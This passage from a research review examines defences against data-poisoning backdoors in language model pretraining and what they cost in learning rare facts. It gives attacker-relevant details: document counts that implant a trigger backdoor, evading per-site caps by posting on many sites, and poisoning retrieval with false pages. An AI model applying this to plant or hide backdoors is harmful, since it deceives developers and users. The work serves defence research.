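"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other inputs that contain it. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work from few examples needs a strong feature, so this assumption follows from the attack's purpose more directly than the others do. The paper illustrates the measure with 100,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10,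 with a red square added to 1% of the images. Nobody could train that many language models of useful size, but the paper's detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less compute. In web text, the line that announces a PGP key might be about as strong a feature as the trigger.

Manoj and Blum seem more optimistic. They prove that filtering and robust learning are nearly equivalent for two-class problems. If a developer can remove enough poison, training on the remaining data gives a classifier that resists every possible trigger. Conversely, a developer who can learn such a classifier from contaminated data can use it to filter that data. A resistant classifier gives a triggered example its true label, so it disagrees with the labels on poisoned examples. The first result allows up to a third of the data to be poisoned, and the second up to a sixth.

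Their theorems do not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because the theorems assume that the learner knows the set of possible triggers and that no trigger changes an input's true label. A developer who knows the possible triggers can also test for poison by training a classifier to answer correctly under the worst of them. If no classifier can do this well on the training data, the data are corrupt. In a trial on handwritten digits, the training error under this test rose with the share of poisoned data.

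The assumption suits small marks on photographs much better than text. Any phrase, name or style in a web corpus could be a trigger, and most phrases should change what comes next, so a model that ignored all of them could not predict text. The equivalence is useful mainly because it shows that, in the setting it covers, no training method can provide full resistance if filtering is impossible.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes several backdoors that are provably undetectable under standard assumptions about which computations are hard. The attacker in these constructions trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. Someone who only publishes web pages can do neither, so the constructions do not show that poisoned text is undetectable.

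Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Their example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the procedure picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The three calls together go wrong at most about 45% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. Corrupting the program's answer for one particular sum would hardly matter, because the procedure almost never runs the program on that sum.

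Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other well-structured functions. In those cases, the answers at random inputs determine the answer at the input of interest. Nobody has shown that the next word in a text has such a structure. Their method also cleans a trained model's answers without changing the training data.

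When a backdoor does come from poisoned data, the model has to learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, as Kaneko points out. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too, so poisoning cannot implant a rule that only the attacker can work out. In Kaneko's experiments with exact labels, the attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples.

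The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly separates from detecting whether a backdoor exists. It assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, that the defender can inspect the whole model, and that the defender has representative inputs marked as triggered or not. For the gibberish backdoor, a developer with 250 such examples would already have found the kind of text that the filter was meant to find. The theorem is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggered inputs and want to know what else sets off the behaviour.

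### Choosing data and limiting sources

A developer can also select examples that are likely to be clean, rather than look for poisoned ones. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) does this for image classifiers, which usually learn poisoned examples quickly and become very confident about them. The method measures the model's uncertainty about each example after every pass through the data, averages the results, and trains a new model only on examples with high average uncertainty. Measurements from a single pass were unreliable, especially late in training, when the model had become confident about clean examples too. The method stopped every backdoor tested with little loss of accuracy, and it needed no separate set of clean images.

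Their analysis of selection rules used CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, about 31,000 times the share in the largest gibberish run. Pretraining also typically passes over most documents only once or a few times, which leaves little to average. The rule would keep the documents that implant the gibberish backdoor, because no model can predict random tokens with confidence and their uncertainty would be very high. A check for unpredictable text might catch them, but it would be useless against a backdoor that produces an ordinary command. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies that each selection rule protects against the behaviours that fit its assumption.

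Choosing documents by source does not depend on what the poison looks like. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, in addition to screening for poison. They warn that filtering is hard because an attack needs so little poison and the same share of poison works better in larger models. Giving anonymous text less weight has a limited effect. Keeping a random half of it means an attacker has to plant twice as many documents, but the developer also loses half of the clean anonymous text.

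Limiting how many documents come from each source could do more. Nobody seems to have tested this in pretraining, but the gibberish results allow a rough estimate. With a cap of 20 documents per website, an attacker would need at least 13 websites to place 250 documents, and at least six to exceed the 100 that failed. The cap would have to cover tokens too, since a website could otherwise contribute 20 very long pages.

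The cap bounds each website's influence, in the sense used in robust statistics. With a fixed cap, the attacker still needs the same number of websites however large the corpus grows. That number would rise if the developer collected text from more websites and lowered the cap. With ten times as many websites and a cap of two documents per website, the corpus could stay the same size, but an attacker would need 125 websites to place 250 documents.

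A uniform cap would remove a lot of good text. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining corpus. In a corpus of 155 million documents, that would be about 104,000, and a cap of 20 per website would keep about one in 5,000 of them. Developers would probably exempt such sites and then depend on the sites' own editors to keep poison out. Capping by website also treats each site as a single author, but many people write in a comment section, and one person can write in the comment sections of many sites. Limiting each author's contribution would address this, but web crawls seldom record reliably who wrote what.

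## What would a model lose by ignoring rare patterns?

The main objection to robust pretraining is that methods that limit the influence of a few hundred poisoned documents also limit the influence of a few hundred honest ones. If a prediction has a certificate of 250, removing any 250 documents would leave it unchanged, so it cannot depend on a fact that appears in only 250 documents. Many villages, rare diseases and little-used programming libraries may have no more coverage than that.

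### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019) formalised the objection in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. In the basic model, inputs come in N kinds, and knowing the right answer for one kind may help little with the others. The learner sees n examples and does not know in advance how common each kind is. A kind that appears once in training may have a frequency of about 1/n, so that it will probably come up again and is worth learning, or it may be so rare that it will never recur. The learner cannot tell which from one example, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy.

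Feldman's theorem puts a price on each kind that the learner has seen but still gets wrong:

error ≥ lowest possible error + Σ τ_ℓ U_ℓ.

Here U_ℓ is the number of kinds the learner gets wrong among those that appeared ℓ times in training, and τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared ℓ times.

In Feldman's example, n and N are both 50,000 and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest kind. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Getting all of those kinds wrong adds 0.47 × 17%, or 8 percentage points, to the error. If there are ten equally common answers, guessing reduces this by a tenth, to Feldman's figure of about 7 points. Even the best learner would have an error of about 15%, from kinds missing from its training data.

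The same formula gives the error added by ignoring every kind seen no more than a given number of times. The table shows this added error, assuming no lucky guesses, for Feldman's example and for one the size of the largest gibberish corpus.

| Learner ignores kinds seen at most | 50,000 kinds and examples | 155 million kinds and examples |
|---|---|---|
| once | 8% | 5% |
| 10 times | 25% | 15% |
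| 100 times | 45% | 26% |
| 250 times | 53% | 31% |

A model trained on real text would lose less, because one document can teach many things and it can infer some facts from others. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. Experiments on images provide some direct evidence, however. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified the training images that networks had memorised. Some were outliers or had wrong labels, while others were correctly labelled but unusual. Training without the memorised images significantly lowered accuracy on new images.

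Under Feldman's argument, a learner need not memorise a wrong label if many other examples of the same kind show the right answer, and memorising it can do harm. A false claim about the capital of France is an error of this sort. But a trigger that never occurs in clean text is like a kind of example that appears only in the poisoned data, so no clean examples show the right answer.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses a simplified version of Feldman's model to show a limit on defences. Suppose n examples come from k separate groups, and the learner decides each group's answer from that group alone. An attacker then needs at most n/k examples to change the classifier more often than not, because at least one group has no more than n/k examples and the attacker can add an equal number of false ones. For a given n, more varied data has more groups, so the attack can be smaller.

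### How many documents does a fact need?

Three recent experiments controlled how often a model saw a fact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text and trained a model with 42 million parameters on the mixture. The model rarely learned details it had seen eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures.

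In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used short documents that expressed each invented fact in different words. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on four-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

| What the model had to learn | Documents | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A detail in a biography (Lu and Zhang) | 10–100 | 600–6,300 |
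| An invented fact in varied wording (Gaber and colleagues) | 300–1,000 | 6,000–20,000 |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 101–250 | 170,000–420,000 |

A threshold high enough to exclude a backdoor implanted with 250 documents would also exclude details that a model can learn from 10 to 100 documents. A threshold on tokens would be worse, because both kinds of fact took far fewer tokens to learn than the backdoor did.

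The number also depends on the prompt. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the preceding text, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

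Wei and colleagues also inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly all tests, extra copies improved recall more slowly in the larger corpus. Forgetting may be the reason, since the finished model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. Adding clean text did not dilute the gibberish backdoor in this way, perhaps because ordinary text seldom changes the model's response to a string that never appears in it. If that difference holds at larger scales, adding clean text would raise the number of documents needed to teach a rare fact but not the number needed to implant such a backdoor.

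For real facts, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with about 10,000. The number of documents that teach the fact is lower than these counts, since only a third of the documents in a sample contained enough information to answer the question.

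Rare facts are also the easiest to overturn. Suppose 200 documents state a fact and the most efficient learner needs 20 of them to learn it. Then, under the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues, no defence could tolerate more than about ten poisoned documents on that fact, ignoring constants.

### What limiting influence has cost

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured how a poisoning defence affects rare groups. The defence, EPIc, repeatedly removes training images whose gradients are far from those of other images. The researchers trained a network to tell whether the person in a portrait was blond, and blond men were the rarest group. The lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5% when EPIc ran normally and 54.8% when the researchers prevented it from removing images of blond men. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, was 94% in both cases,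 so it did not reveal the loss.

Helping a model learn from rare groups can also help it learn a backdoor. One method trains a network, finds the images it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round. On the portraits, this also gave extra weight to nearly all the poisoned images, and the backdoor's success rate was 97.7%. When the researchers kept the poison out of the extra-weight set, the rate was 0.3%. Combining the two approaches did not resolve the conflict.

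Differential privacy limits every example's influence, and the resulting loss of accuracy is clearest for facts. VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, was less accurate than Gemma 3 on scientific topics, perhaps partly because its training data were older. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* also compares it with Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture. Gemma 2 scored 50.3% and VaultGemma 39.5%, so the data alone do not explain the gap, although Gemma 2 also has twice as many parameters. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, even though its training data predate the articles in the test.

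The same paper describes a controlled test in which GPT-2 trained for 15 passes on invented facts. Without privacy noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At a privacy budget of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At budgets of 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These numbers do not apply directly to VaultGemma, because its much larger batches make the noise less harmful.

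Lu and Zhang's results suggest that average loss is a poor measure of such harm. Training with 4-bit numbers, which adds errors to the gradients, raised the average loss on web text by only about 2%, but the model needed 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same facts. In their tests on biographies alone, random noise in the gradients also raised the number of exposures needed but barely changed the loss. A developer who tests a robust training method should therefore measure recall of rare facts separately.

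### A theorem about one defence

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that protecting a model against poisoning always reduces its ability to fit data. Granziol studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training example, and uses it as an exact model of very wide neural networks.

Suppose m poisoned examples are nearly identical to one another and to the triggered input. If we scale their similarity and their false label to 1, they move the prediction by about

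m/(m + nλ),

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated fits. This is the one-weight formula with a penalty that grows with the dataset. In this setting, a fixed number of poisoned examples therefore has less effect as n grows, unlike in the gibberish experiment.

The defence adds a second penalty, of strength κ, on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. Granziol's theorem concerns the effective degrees of freedom,

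tr[K(K + λI + κG)⁻¹],

which is roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit. K lists the similarities between training examples, and G measures how quickly those similarities change with the input. The theorem states that as κ rises, the degrees of freedom fall and the error on the training data rises. To fit an isolated exception, a model's predictions must change sharply around it. The penalty discourages this whether the exception is poisoned or true.

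Granziol concludes that "no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power", but the theorem covers only this penalty in this type of model. It does not show that voting, filtering or limits on sources must also reduce expressive power. A model that fits its training data less well does not always make worse predictions on new data.

Granziol tested networks that classify small images, not language models. The experiments do show a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the backdoor. In one set of runs with 2% poison, making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 7% and accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long with the stronger penalty brought accuracy back to 79%, but the backdoor's success rate rose to 71%.

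### Counting sources instead of documents

One reply to the objection is that a true fact may have many independent sources, while one attacker's documents may not. A developer could then limit each source's influence, for example by capping the number of documents per website, and still keep facts that many sites support.

The evidence for this is indirect. Kandpal and colleagues compared their document counts across five text collections, including Wikipedia and several large web corpora. The rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the collections ranked the questions in the same order. Facts with many documents in one collection tend to have many in the others. But the collections partly overlap, and the evidence is weakest for the rarest facts. Trivia questions mostly concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, and some of the rarest facts may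 appear on a single site.

Honest sources also differ in what they cover. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) describes a lower bound on the error of averages that limit each user's influence. This bound grows in proportion to how much honest users differ. Honest sources differ a great deal on rare knowledge, since most do not mention it.

An attacker with many sources could defeat this defence. Suppose a developer ignores any pattern that appears on fewer than 20 websites. An attacker could get a pattern past this filter by posting it in comments on 20 sites, and the filter would still discard a true fact that appears on only 19. A website count may therefore not be much harder to fake than a document count, and using it helps only to the extent that an attacker finds it harder to add a new source than a new document.

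### A higher standard for behaviours

A developer could also let a model learn an unusual fact from slight evidence but require much more evidence before it adopts an unusual behaviour, such as sending a user's password to a stranger. Feldman's argument partly supports this distinction, because a learner need not memorise an exception when many similar examples show the right answer. Developers can write thousands of examples of an agent keeping passwords private, which helps if the model treats a request containing the trigger as another such case.

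Some experiments suggest that it can, since corrections that did not contain the attacker's trigger worked for Souly and colleagues and for Kim and Lee. But the strongest command backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived ordinary post-training. The developer also has to know which behaviours to rule out, and a false drug dose looks like any other fact even though it could be as dangerous as a malicious command.

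Many sources help the attacker less here, because the standard applies to what the model does, regardless of where it learned it. The attacker could still use them to plant more documents, but in the log-odds model each poisoned document adds less once the behaviour is likely.

### Looking facts up

A model that ignores rare facts in training could still look them up through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval makes accuracy depend much less on how many training documents cover a fact, provided the search finds a relevant document. The search still worked somewhat better for well-documented facts. *RPDR* (2026) also uses retrieval for questions about rare subjects, because models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

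An attacker with many sources can also target retrieval. If a search for an obscure village finds three genuine pages, four false ones would outnumber them, so an attack on one answer might need far fewer than 250 documents. But the false pages would affect only questions whose searches return them, and the developer could delete them without retraining the model.
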